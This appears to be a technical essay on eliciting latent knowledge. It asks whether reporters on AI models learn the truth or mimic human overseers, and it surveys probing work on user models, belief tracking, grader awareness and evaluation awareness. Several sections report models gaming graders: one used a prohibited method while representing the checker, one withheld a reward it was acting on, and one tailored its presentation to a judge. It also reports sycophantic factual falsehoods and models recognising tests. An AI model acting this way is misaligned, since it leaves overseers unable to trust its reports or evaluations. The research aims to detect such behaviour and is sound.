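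Cosmos 3's reasoner can answer questions in words, but it can't access the generator's internal numbers because information flows only from the reasoner to the generator. If a user asks whether anyone is hurt, the reasoner has only the finished clip to go on, which is the same evidence the annotator has. The clip shows a truck and no collision, so the reasoner would probably answer "no one hurt" even if it had never learned to imitate anyone.

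To find out what, if anything, the generator represents behind the truck, engineers would have to train a reporter on the generator's internal activations. The result could be a reporter that describes what the generator represents, or one that describes what a human overseer would believe. Whatever knowledge the generator has kept from Qwen3-VL could make either reporter easier to learn, so the fact that Cosmos 3 started from a language model doesn't settle which one training would favour.

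## Language models as predictors of human judgment

A model that predicts chess moves does better by estimating how well the players are playing. A language model has many more reasons to represent people, because people wrote most of the text it learns from, and what they write next depends on what they know and want. Suppose a car hits a cyclist behind a truck. A witness whose view was blocked by the truck will probably write that the cyclist rode on, while an investigator who has seen footage from the far side will write that a car hit the cyclist. A language model that represented only the events in the street, and not what each writer knew about them, would predict one of these accounts badly.

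Writers also adapt to their readers. A doctor writes "myocardial infarction" to a colleague and "heart attack" to a patient, so estimating the reader's education helps predict the words. Much text consists of judgments, such as reviews, court rulings, and viewers' comments about whether the cyclist in a dashcam video was all right. Unlike a driving model, a language model has to predict such comments.

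Training could produce a language model that doesn't represent anyone's mind, since a model can predict much text from shallower regularities, such as the tendency of online comments to agree with the one above. Researchers have looked for evidence that language models do represent people's minds, both in the models' internal states and in how accurately they predict people's choices and labels.

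### A chatbot's model of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activations of Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned attribute, such as being over 64. The researchers added the start of a reply to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at its last token. On new conversations, probes at the best layer were 98% accurate for age, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

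Accuracy generally rose with depth, which suggested to Chen and colleagues that the probes weren't just picking up words from the conversation. Okamoto and Sarti saw the opposite pattern for a partner's expertise, which a probe could read in early layers but hardly at all by layer 40. The added sentence may explain part of the difference, because it makes the user's age the next thing to predict, so computing the age at that point helps the model's prediction.

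The probes were less accurate with real users. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings during a chat and tried it on 19 people. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 were adults with at least a college degree, and 11 were women. If none was over 64, a dashboard that showed "adult, female, college" to everyone would have been right about 86% of the time.

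Changing the model's representation of the user gives better evidence that the representation affects its answers. The team trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's message, then added the probes' directions to the model's activations while it answered. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then tried to match each of two answers to the setting that produced it. It succeeded on every question for age and education, 97% for socioeconomic status and 93% for gender. In one case, the chatbot originally offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available.

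The model therefore uses its representation of the user. Age and education describe the user, but a human simulator must predict what that user would conclude from a particular clip.

### What a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of belief inside a model. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They then trained probes on each attention head, a component that moves information between words, to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it.

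These questions correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator, with Noor as the viewer. The answers differ only if she misses the swap.

Many heads accurately represented the truth. Most did no better than guessing on Noor's belief, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. A simple reporter reading Mistral-7B would therefore have found the truth in many more heads than the belief, which favours the direct translator. This advantage might not hold for the truck clip, because these stories state the facts, while a driving model has to infer what happens out of sight.

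Zhu and colleagues then steered the model in the direction that the probes associated with "the character believes it, but it is false". The table shows how often each model picked the character's belief from two options.

| Model and intervention | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
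| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Without steering, Mistral-7B usually gave the true contents of the pitcher when asked what a mistaken character believed. A human simulator makes the opposite error. Steering improved Mistral-7B's overall performance on the stories. For DeepSeek-7B, steering barely changed the share of stories in which the model answered both versions correctly, so it may mainly have made the model more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, whether or not she was.

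These are small, old models. On the same test without steering, GPT-4 correctly identified 98% of the mistaken beliefs, but only 53% when it had to infer the belief from what the character did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that frontier models now match people on many tests of this kind. It also reports that the smaller models' internal representation of the facts stays fairly stable when the wording changes, but their representation of other people's beliefs can shift with changes that shouldn't matter.

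*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the probing to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes in video as well as text. Many of its attention heads encoded what a character in a two-dimensional grid world believed. Watching a video is closer to an annotator's situation than reading a story, although the grid world is far simpler than a real street.

### How a model works out what someone could know

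Probes show that a belief is readable, but not how the model arrives at it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

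The model gives each person, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance. At the word "coffee" it stores the markers for the second person, second container and second drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their markers to find the matching entry and retrieves the marker for the second drink. A few layers later, it uses that marker to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

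They tested this account by copying activations from one run of the model into another. In one test, the original story's answer was coffee and the other story's answer was tea, the first drink in that story. Copying the last token's activations after layer 56 changed the answer to tea in all 80 cases. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, the first drink in the original story. Beer was not the answer to either story, so at that stage the model must have been carrying something like "the first drink" and not yet the name of one.

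Other stories said whether one character could see what the other did. The model forms a marker for that relation and later uses it to add the observed character's actions to the observer's knowledge. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character could not see the other's actions and replaced the model's internal numbers for the visibility sentence with those from a story in which she could. Replacing them at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. At layers 24 to 31, the answer changed only when they also replaced the numbers for the question, as one would expect if the model was matching a pointer in one sentence against an address in the other.

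A human simulator needs this restriction because it gives an observer only the facts she could have seen. The evidence comes only from stories that state who can see what, and only from those the model answered correctly, so it shows how the model succeeds but not how often. Recognizing from a video that a truck blocks someone's view is a different skill. The prompt also told the model to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something, whereas an annotator who can't see behind the truck assumes that the cyclist rode on.

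Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would produce lookbacks because a model reads text in order without knowing what comes next, so it helps to store facts where they will be easy to find instead of answering every possible question in advance. If so, a reporter that read the model's state before anyone asked about Carla might find the information needed to work out her belief but not the belief itself. It would then have to do the lookup or prompt the model to do it, which would make the human simulator longer.

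### Centaur and the prediction of choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) measured how well a language model can predict what people do. They built the model, Centaur, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript describes what a participant saw and which key they pressed, and the training loss counted only the key presses. Training left Llama's own weights unchanged and adjusted only a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's.

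They then tested the model on participants left out of its training data, averaging −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Dividing by ln 2 converts this average to bits per choice. Voita and Titov's code length is also measured in bits.

| Predictor | Average −ln p | Typical probability of the actual choice | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% | 0.63 |
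| Psychologists' models, each built for a particular kind of task | 0.56 | 57% | 0.81 |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% | 0.84 |

Llama came close to the specialised models without any training on the experiments, so it had already learned from predicting text something about how people choose. In an experiment with an unfamiliar cover story, Centaur averaged 0.51, better than the psychologists' model at 0.61 and Llama at 0.63 (lower is better).

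Centaur predicts each choice from the same person's earlier choices, so it could in principle adapt to individuals. Its average score doesn't show how much it adapts, because learning habits that nearly everyone shares would also improve the score. In one simulated task, Centaur reproduced both the typical strategy and the range of strategies across the population, but a model can do this without identifying which strategy a given person uses.

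Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on superficial patterns. They took the four tasks on which it did best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur got worse but still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding suggest that it exploits cues such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate responses.

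The last condition is their best evidence. The order to output J is a much weaker test, because Centaur was trained to predict people, and the transcript still showed someone ignoring the order. With the instructions removed, the remaining text still described the outcome of each choice, so a reader could often guess the task.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions it as a theory of the mind. A human simulator only has to predict the label, so the reliance on shortcuts matters more here than whether the model explains the mind. A reporter could match many labels by learning that annotators mark "no one hurt" in long runs, but it would have no particular tendency to be wrong about the truck.

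### Average judgments and individual mistakes

A predictor that always gives the correct answer will agree with a good annotator most of the time, so high agreement doesn't show that a model can copy her errors. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 driving clips and gets 60 wrong. One predictor labels every clip correctly, and another copies 40 of her mistakes but makes 50 of its own on clips she got right. The first agrees with her on 940 clips and the second on 930, even though only the second reproduces any of her errors.

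| | Predictor that gives the facts | Predictor that copies mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her when she is right (940 clips) | 940 | 890 |
| Agrees with her when she is wrong (60 clips) | 0 | 40 |
| Overall agreement | 94% | 93% |

The predictor that outputs the facts scores higher, though it has no model of the annotator. A researcher who wants to know how well a model could support a human simulator has to look at the 60 clips separately.

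Suppose also that any viewer would make 45 of those 60 mistakes, because the camera didn't show the injury, and that the other 15 are her own errors. A model of a typical viewer could predict the 45 but would need information about her to predict the rest. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano hoped that some training methods would learn the idealised person's answers and leave out the individual's errors. A reporter that did this would still get the 45 wrong.

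Published attempts to predict individuals' judgments from text alone are not encouraging. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) prompted language models to imitate particular experts, using profiles that included the experts' writing and PhD dissertations. The labels varied relatively little between imitated experts. That might be accurate if the experts do label alike, but it is not evidence that the models can tell one expert's mistakes from another's.

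Models that do predict individual annotators usually learn from those annotators' own labels. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes some that give each annotator a separate output head and others that represent each annotator by a list of numbers, which works for thousands of people with few labels each. Jury Learning, for example, predicts individual votes from the text and information about the annotator and their demographic group. In the terms of the reuse argument, a human simulator would have to get this information about individual annotators from its training labels, because the world model doesn't already contain it.

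Predicting where people will disagree is also hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tests whether six features of texts, including hedged language, predict disagreement. Human coders disagreed more on longer texts, but no other feature had a statistically significant association with their disagreement, and none of the six predicted disagreement among language models. The paper conjectures that ambiguity depends on each task's category boundaries. One of its examples is whether a passage about threats to a country's survival counts as presenting climate change as a security issue. A language model might understand every word in that passage and still not know whether these coders would put it in that category.

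The prompts may explain some of the poor results. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that Lee and colleagues, who reported limited performance in 2023, had asked models for answers without telling them to consider that people might disagree. Their result may therefore understate what the models could do. However, even a perfect forecast that 30% of annotators will miss an injury doesn't identify which ones will.

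### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they believe or want to hear. Chen and colleagues mention it as one way a chatbot may tailor its answers to a user's political and demographic attributes. It looks like an everyday form of human simulation, because the answer follows the user's belief when that belief is wrong.

A chatbot may agree with a user for simpler reasons than modelling her beliefs. If she writes "I'm sure nobody was hurt" and the chatbot agrees, it may be repeating the claim from the prompt without inferring what she believes. People who rated its answers during training may have preferred agreeable ones, which would teach it a general habit of agreeing, though this leaves open whether it also represents those raters. A user's opinion is also often good evidence, and deferring to her is reasonable if she was at the scene.

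A sharper test would leave the user's belief unstated, so that the chatbot has no opinion to repeat. Suppose the chatbot has read a police report describing the collision behind the truck, and a user says only that she has watched the dashcam clip and asks whether anyone was hurt. If the chatbot answers "no" to her but "yes" to someone who says he wrote the report, the difference probably comes from an inference about what each of them believes. A researcher could then steer the model's representation of the user's belief and check whether the answer changes.

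The experiments by Chen and colleagues come close to that last step, but they steered demographic attributes rather than beliefs. Most of their questions, like the one about hair, have answers that should vary with the user. The answer about flights to Hawaii is more troubling because a factual claim changed with the user's apparent income, but the model could have done this without representing any of the user's beliefs. These experiments also don't show how a newly trained reporter would generalise. Experiments that train strong models on weaker models' flawed labels bear more directly on that question.

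### Which parts of the formula language models supply

The fuller version of Christiano's formula was

label = Answer_J(q, P_J(s | what J noticed in ω)), apart from random slips

and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Part | Evidence | How well language models supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a belief into words | Correct answers about what characters believe | Well |
| What people in general expect and choose | Llama nearly matches psychologists' models, and Centaur beats them | Fairly well, for situations described in text |
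| What a person could have noticed | Lookbacks and belief probes | Well in short stories that say who saw what, with little evidence on real video |
| These labelers' rules for the permitted answers | Disagreement that depends on each task's category boundaries | Poorly, unless the prompt or the labels supply the rules |
| One labeler's own oversights | Imitated experts who label much alike | Poorly, without that person's labels |

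Putting beliefs into words is useful to both reporters, so a language model's skill at this doesn't by itself favour the human simulator. Only the simulator needs to model the limits on what a viewer could have noticed, and language models can do at least a version of this.

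## Language models that represent their own graders

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by having graders score its outputs, then adjusting the model to produce more outputs like those that scored well. A model might score better by representing the grader as well as the task. The driving, chess and story experiments gave no evidence that models do this.

Researchers looked for such representations in large language models in 2026. Some of what they found would help a human simulator much more than the rest. Suppose a language model answers questions about the truck clip. It might recognise that the clip belongs to a test. It might represent what the grader will reward, such as an answer that admits uncertainty. Or it might represent the annotator's belief that the cyclist rode on. A model can do any one of these without the others.

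### When the grader is not a person

Programs and other models do much of the grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the report released with these two versions of one model, describes coding tasks in which another model scores Claude's behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, mentions a task in which, according to its instructions, most of the reward would come from making failing software tests pass, which a program can check.

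The kind of grader matters a lot for a reporter. If a simulator rendered the truck clip, a complete record of the scene exists.

| Grader | What it has to go on | Answer it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator | The clip | "No one hurt" |
| A program | The simulator's record of every position | "Someone hurt" |
| A language model | The clip and some marking instructions | Probably "no one hurt" |

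A reporter that learned to predict the program's marks would give the same answer as the direct translator. The language model is an intermediate case because it learned from text that people wrote, so it may share the annotator's assumption about the truck, but may also have preferences that no annotator has. Evidence that Claude represents this kind of grader is therefore only partly evidence about human overseers.

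### Turning activations into text

Most of the evidence about graders comes from a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, called the activation verbalizer, takes the model's internal numbers at one token and one layer and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training makes the following loss small:

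loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the list of internal numbers, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of h over many texts. If always guessing h̄ gave an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the fraction would be 0.7. Theirs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

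This loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor could turn back into the original numbers. The two copies could in principle have developed a private code, but shuffling a description's points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

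The verbalizer does invent content, though. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat through training. They could only check claims about the text the model had read. There is no similar way to check the kind of claim that matters here, such as that the model expects a grader to look at its code.

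A verbalizer is a sort of reporter, and it could go wrong much as a human simulator does. Opus 4.5 wrote the initial summaries, prompted to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. It saw the snippet but not the activations, so the verbalizer started out imitating an outside reader's guesses. An outside reader shown a coding task with tests would guess that the model was thinking about passing them. Training for reconstruction should push the verbalizer towards what the activations contain, but the steady rate of false claims suggests that plausible guesses can survive this training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases and that a verbalizer could infer more than the activations contain.

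One of their experiments gives better evidence because it changes the model's behaviour. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the verbalizer's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at a single token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change.

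The description had therefore captured something the model was using. But Opus 4.6 only had to read the reward rule in its prompt, whereas a model in ordinary training would usually have to infer what its grader likes. The result was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered it and it did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic uses the term grader awareness for internal representations of being graded. During the training of Mythos Preview, the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes mentioned a grader when the model's own text did not. Anthropic calls this rare and presents two cases. In one, the model used a method its instructions prohibited, and the descriptions referred to a checker and what it would probably look at. In the other, a coding task, they referred to a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, with phrases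 such as "grading will check this". The instructions for this task mentioned reward, so the model didn't have to infer that its result would be scored.

Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large set of learned features. It found features for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. It still trusts the verbalizer because the descriptions recurred at so many tokens, and it suspects its set of features was too small. Anthropic did not test whether the representation affected what the model wrote.

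The later card has more systematic measurements, but Anthropic took them on a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released, and warns that the final model could give significantly different results. Anthropic sorted its coding tasks by how likely a model was to exploit a model-based grader, to compare a high-risk group with a low-risk one. It ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a judge mark any description that mentioned grading. Claude then read the marked descriptions, along with a summary of the transcript and its training task, and classified the awareness as nominal or exploitative. Awareness is nominal if the model represents only the existence of a grader, and exploitative if it also represents how the grader will interpret the model's actions.

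Most of the awareness was nominal, and the rest exploitative. Both kinds were considerably more common in the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. In those tasks, both rose during training, nominal awareness more than exploitative. Anthropic also ran a monitor on the model's written reasoning alone, to flag references to guidelines that the task didn't contain. It flagged more transcripts as training went on, but far fewer in total than the verbalizer did.

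Because the verbalizer can invent things, Anthropic compared its output with linear probes. Each probe is the difference between the model's activations on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and on a longer version, such as one adding that an LLM judge would grade the style. Transcripts that the verbalizer had flagged scored higher on these probes than other transcripts from the same group of tasks.

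The probes are a valuable check because the rest of the procedure depends heavily on Claude. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model, Claude wrote the summaries it first learned from, and Claude classified the verbalizer's descriptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier Anthropic card, warns that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A probe doesn't share those assumptions, though it could be responding to some other feature of tasks that look like training.

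Anthropic then weakened the grader representations while the model worked on a sample of the high-risk tasks. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when Anthropic used the direction most specific to exploiting an LLM judge. The change mainly affected how the model presented its work, not the overall content of its solutions. So the model represented something about the grader, and this representation encouraged habits that the grader rewarded.

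Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic. When the company edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became rarer and the reward fell, but the verbalizer detected only modestly less grader awareness. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also encourage the habits. Anthropic doesn't consider the findings a cause for concern about the model's alignment, but it recommends monitoring, since grader awareness could affect how behaviour carries over from training to use.

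### Recognising a test

Researchers have studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in more models than they have grader awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on Opus 4.6's answers in 16 evaluations and flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens produced a description that mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

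Counting a transcript when any one of 50 tokens is flagged makes the result sensitive to mistakes. If the procedure wrongly flags a single token with probability p, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags a transcript with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. An error rate of one token in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, and one in a hundred would wrongly flag about 40%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only to compare conditions, and say that a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks a test is 20% likely. As expected, measured awareness rose or fell when they strengthened or weakened the model's representation of being tested, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. The same sensitivity would affect Anthropic's measurements of grader awareness, though Claude's second reading should remove some mistakes.

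Anthropic had a model hold test conversations with Mythos Preview and removed the conversations that openly mentioned evaluation. Of the remaining turns, 7.6% showed awareness of being evaluated, usually without Mythos Preview mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such awareness. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the verbalizer with probes and with asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. Each method distinguished tests from real use, but their scores for individual transcripts were only weakly correlated. Either the methods pick up different parts of evaluation awareness, or some of them measure it poorly.

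In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, independent researchers Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found a similar gap between what models represent and what they write. They built a probe for each model from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They tested whether the probes could separate real users' messages from benchmark questions. At its best layer, each model's probe scored above 0.7 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen benchmark question as more test-like than a randomly chosen user message. Guessing would score 0.5.

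A judge model then read 3,000 answers from each model to questions from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of every model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and no more than 0.2% expressed it explicitly or showed the model adapting to it. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 across all models and layers, about what a random direction would give. However, strengthening the probe's direction made the models mention tests more often.

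Heidari and colleagues also examined the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. The probe already worked on the base version, which had learned only to predict text. Further training on examples of good answers made the probe more accurate. A model can therefore learn to tell exam questions from ordinary conversation without ever having a grader. Removing all information about grading from later training would not remove this ability.

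In these studies, the researchers did not know for certain whether the model had recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that signals this in its answers. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they think someone is testing them. Further training removed most of the model's reasoning about tests but kept the sign. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, with or without a statement about whether this was a test.

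| Prompts | No statement | "This is a test" | "This is not a test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real users' messages (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The model therefore understood the sign's purpose, but it mostly recognised exam formats when it wasn't asked to look for tests. It rarely recognised harmful requests as tests, though the original Qwen model sometimes did.

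Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best of each kind had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. On one set, none of the three did better than chance. They did not test natural language autoencoders. Their evidence comes from one model. The sign is also an expression of awareness, so awareness that never reaches the output could be harder to detect.

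A newer model can be better at recognizing evaluations yet mention them less often. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked after an interaction, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But unprompted, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

### What a reporter could reuse

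Suppose a developer trains a reporter on a coding model's activations to answer "Does this program work?" The labelers read the program and the model's summary of it, and sometimes miss a bug.

Recognising a test would hardly help a human simulator, because knowing that someone will check the program doesn't help predict the verdict. Nominal grader awareness has the same limitation. Exploitative awareness could help much more. If the model has an internal estimate of whether a judge will approve the program, and the labelers approve of the same things, a reporter could match the labels by reading that estimate. It would then say that a program works whenever the work looks good enough to be approved. This would be the low-computation human simulator in Christiano's argument, except that the model would have learned what gets approved from a model-based grader.

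The published evidence doesn't show that any model has such a number. The habits that Anthropic traced to grader awareness concern presentation, and a model can know that a judge likes a certain tone without being able to predict which bugs the judge would miss. A researcher could test for this ability with Voita and Titov's code-length method. She would plant bugs in a set of programs, have the grader mark them, and measure how many bits it takes to encode the grader's mistakes given the model's activations. If it took fewer bits with a late version of the model than with an early one, training against the grader would have made that grader easier to simulate. To learn about human overseers, she would have to repeat the measurement with the labelers' mistakes.

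If the reporter is a small network that reads a frozen model, it can use the grader representation only on inputs that activate that representation, and Anthropic found little grader awareness in real use. A reporter that relied on the representation might fit the labels in training and then give erratic answers in real use. If the developer instead trains the coding model itself to answer the question, the labelers become another grader for that model to represent. Its answers might then differ between training and real use, as the presentation habits do.

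A reporter might still be able to use grader representations that a researcher looked for and did not find. Donnelly and colleagues built their detectors from the original Qwen model, without information about what the sign meant. A reporter trains on thousands of labels, from which it would learn where in the activations the representations are.

If exploitative awareness is real, it also supports the hope behind eliciting latent knowledge. A model that represents that its work will look right to a grader despite a fault has to represent both the fault and the grader's likely view of the work. Both reporters would then have a representation to read, and the labels would help determine which reporter training produces.

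## How label errors decide which reporter is learned

The direct translator and the human simulator fit correct labels equally well, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator could also copy any systematic errors in the labels and so achieve a lower loss. Training could still select the translator if it were shorter and there were few enough errors, so the outcome depends on how many mistakes the labelers make and how many of them the simulator can predict.

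### Mistakes that a reporter can predict

Suppose annotators label 100,000 driving clips. In some, a truck hides a collision and the annotator marks "no one hurt". In others, the annotator sees an injury but hits the wrong key.

The direct translator disagrees with both kinds of wrong label. The human simulator matches the labels for the hidden collisions but can't predict the slips, so the slips raise both reporters' losses equally, while the hidden collisions raise only the translator's.

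Whether a mistake is predictable also depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose annotators tend to overlook injuries at the left edge of the screen when something bright moves on the right. A reporter with no knowledge of how people watch a screen would need many examples to distinguish these errors from random noise. If the world model already represents where viewers look, the reporter can predict the errors after a few examples. An overseer model can thus make the same label errors favour the human simulator instead of looking like noise.

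The overseer model has this effect only on the errors it predicts. Language models predict people in general better than they predict one annotator's oversights, so mistakes that almost any viewer would make, such as missing the hidden collision, are likely to become predictable first.

### How many labels it takes to lose a lead

An illustrative sum shows how quickly errors can outweigh a difference in length. Suppose that 2% of yes-or-no labels are wrong and that only the simulator can predict which. The best the translator can do is give its own answer a 98% probability every time. It then needs 0.03 bits to encode each label that agrees with it and 5.6 bits for each that doesn't. The simulator needs almost none, so its average gain is:

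gain per label = −0.02 · log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 · log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

If the world model has no overseer model and translation is simple, the earlier figures give the translator an initial advantage of 41,000 bits. That advantage is gone after about 290,000 labels (41,000 / 0.1414). The table shows how this number of labels changes with the error rate and with the information available to the simulator.

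| Labels that are wrong | What the simulator can predict | Gain per label | Labels needed to cancel 41,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Every mistake | 0.141 bits | 290,000 |
| 2% | That three-quarters of the mistakes fall in a recognisable 5% of clips | 0.052 bits | 783,000 |
| 2% | Nothing about the mistakes | 0 | The lead never disappears |
| 0.1% | Every mistake | 0.011 bits | 3.6 million |

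In the second row, 30% of the labels in the risky clips are wrong. A reporter that had learned only this error rate would be less confident about those clips but would still give the true answer the higher probability. Its answer changes only where it gives the label a more than 50% chance of being wrong.

The translator also does worse if it is overconfident. If it assigns 99.9% probability to its answers, its loss averages 0.20 bits per label, and its lead disappears after about 204,000 labels.

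A reporter can also copy a mistake without simulating anyone. Suppose every wrong label comes from a hidden collision. A translator could add the rule "answer 'no one hurt' if something hides the collision from the camera". If the rule takes 2,000 bits, it saves more bits than it adds after about 14,000 labels, far fewer than the full simulator needs. The resulting reporter answers correctly about everything except hidden collisions, which were the reason for building it.

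If the world model contains an overseer model, the translator may have no initial advantage over the simulator. On Christiano's figures, the simulator is 9,000 bits shorter even before label errors are counted, and every predictable error adds to its advantage. The overseer model favors the simulator both by shortening it and by making more errors predictable.

These calculations assume that training behaves like a simplicity prior and gives every label full weight. Gradient descent often stops long before it has fitted everything it could, so the break-even points are only a rough guide to real training runs.

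### Keeping harmful errors out of the labels

Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as a secondary problem, because training might produce the simulator even from perfect labels. They also argue that a method that favours the translator on perfect labels would still favour it with some small amount of error, and that nobody can say whether data quality is an obstacle without knowing how much error the method tolerates. On the illustrative figures, a 41,000-bit lead would outweigh about 2,000 predictable mistakes in a billion labels.

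Some researchers give the problem a higher priority. Christiano and colleagues cite an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that the best possible predictor of the labels will always work by modeling the person who supplied them. They offer four ways to reduce the problem.

They would start by penalising an answer only if it was unambiguously worse than an alternative, as Christiano also suggested for open questions. This works less well for probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance isn't obviously wrong, though they think drawing many samples from the predictor can solve the problem.

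They would also train an AI critic to point out ways a labeler might be mistaken. The labeler could then decline to judge, and the example would do no harm. They expect finding such mistakes to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict events, people's judgments and the truth. An overseer model would help the critic as it helps the simulator, since both have to predict where people go wrong.

A third remedy is to use fewer labels. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. But some ways of learning from fewer labels are dangerous. For example, a reporter that shares weights with the predictor may learn quickly by reusing the predictor's knowledge of people.

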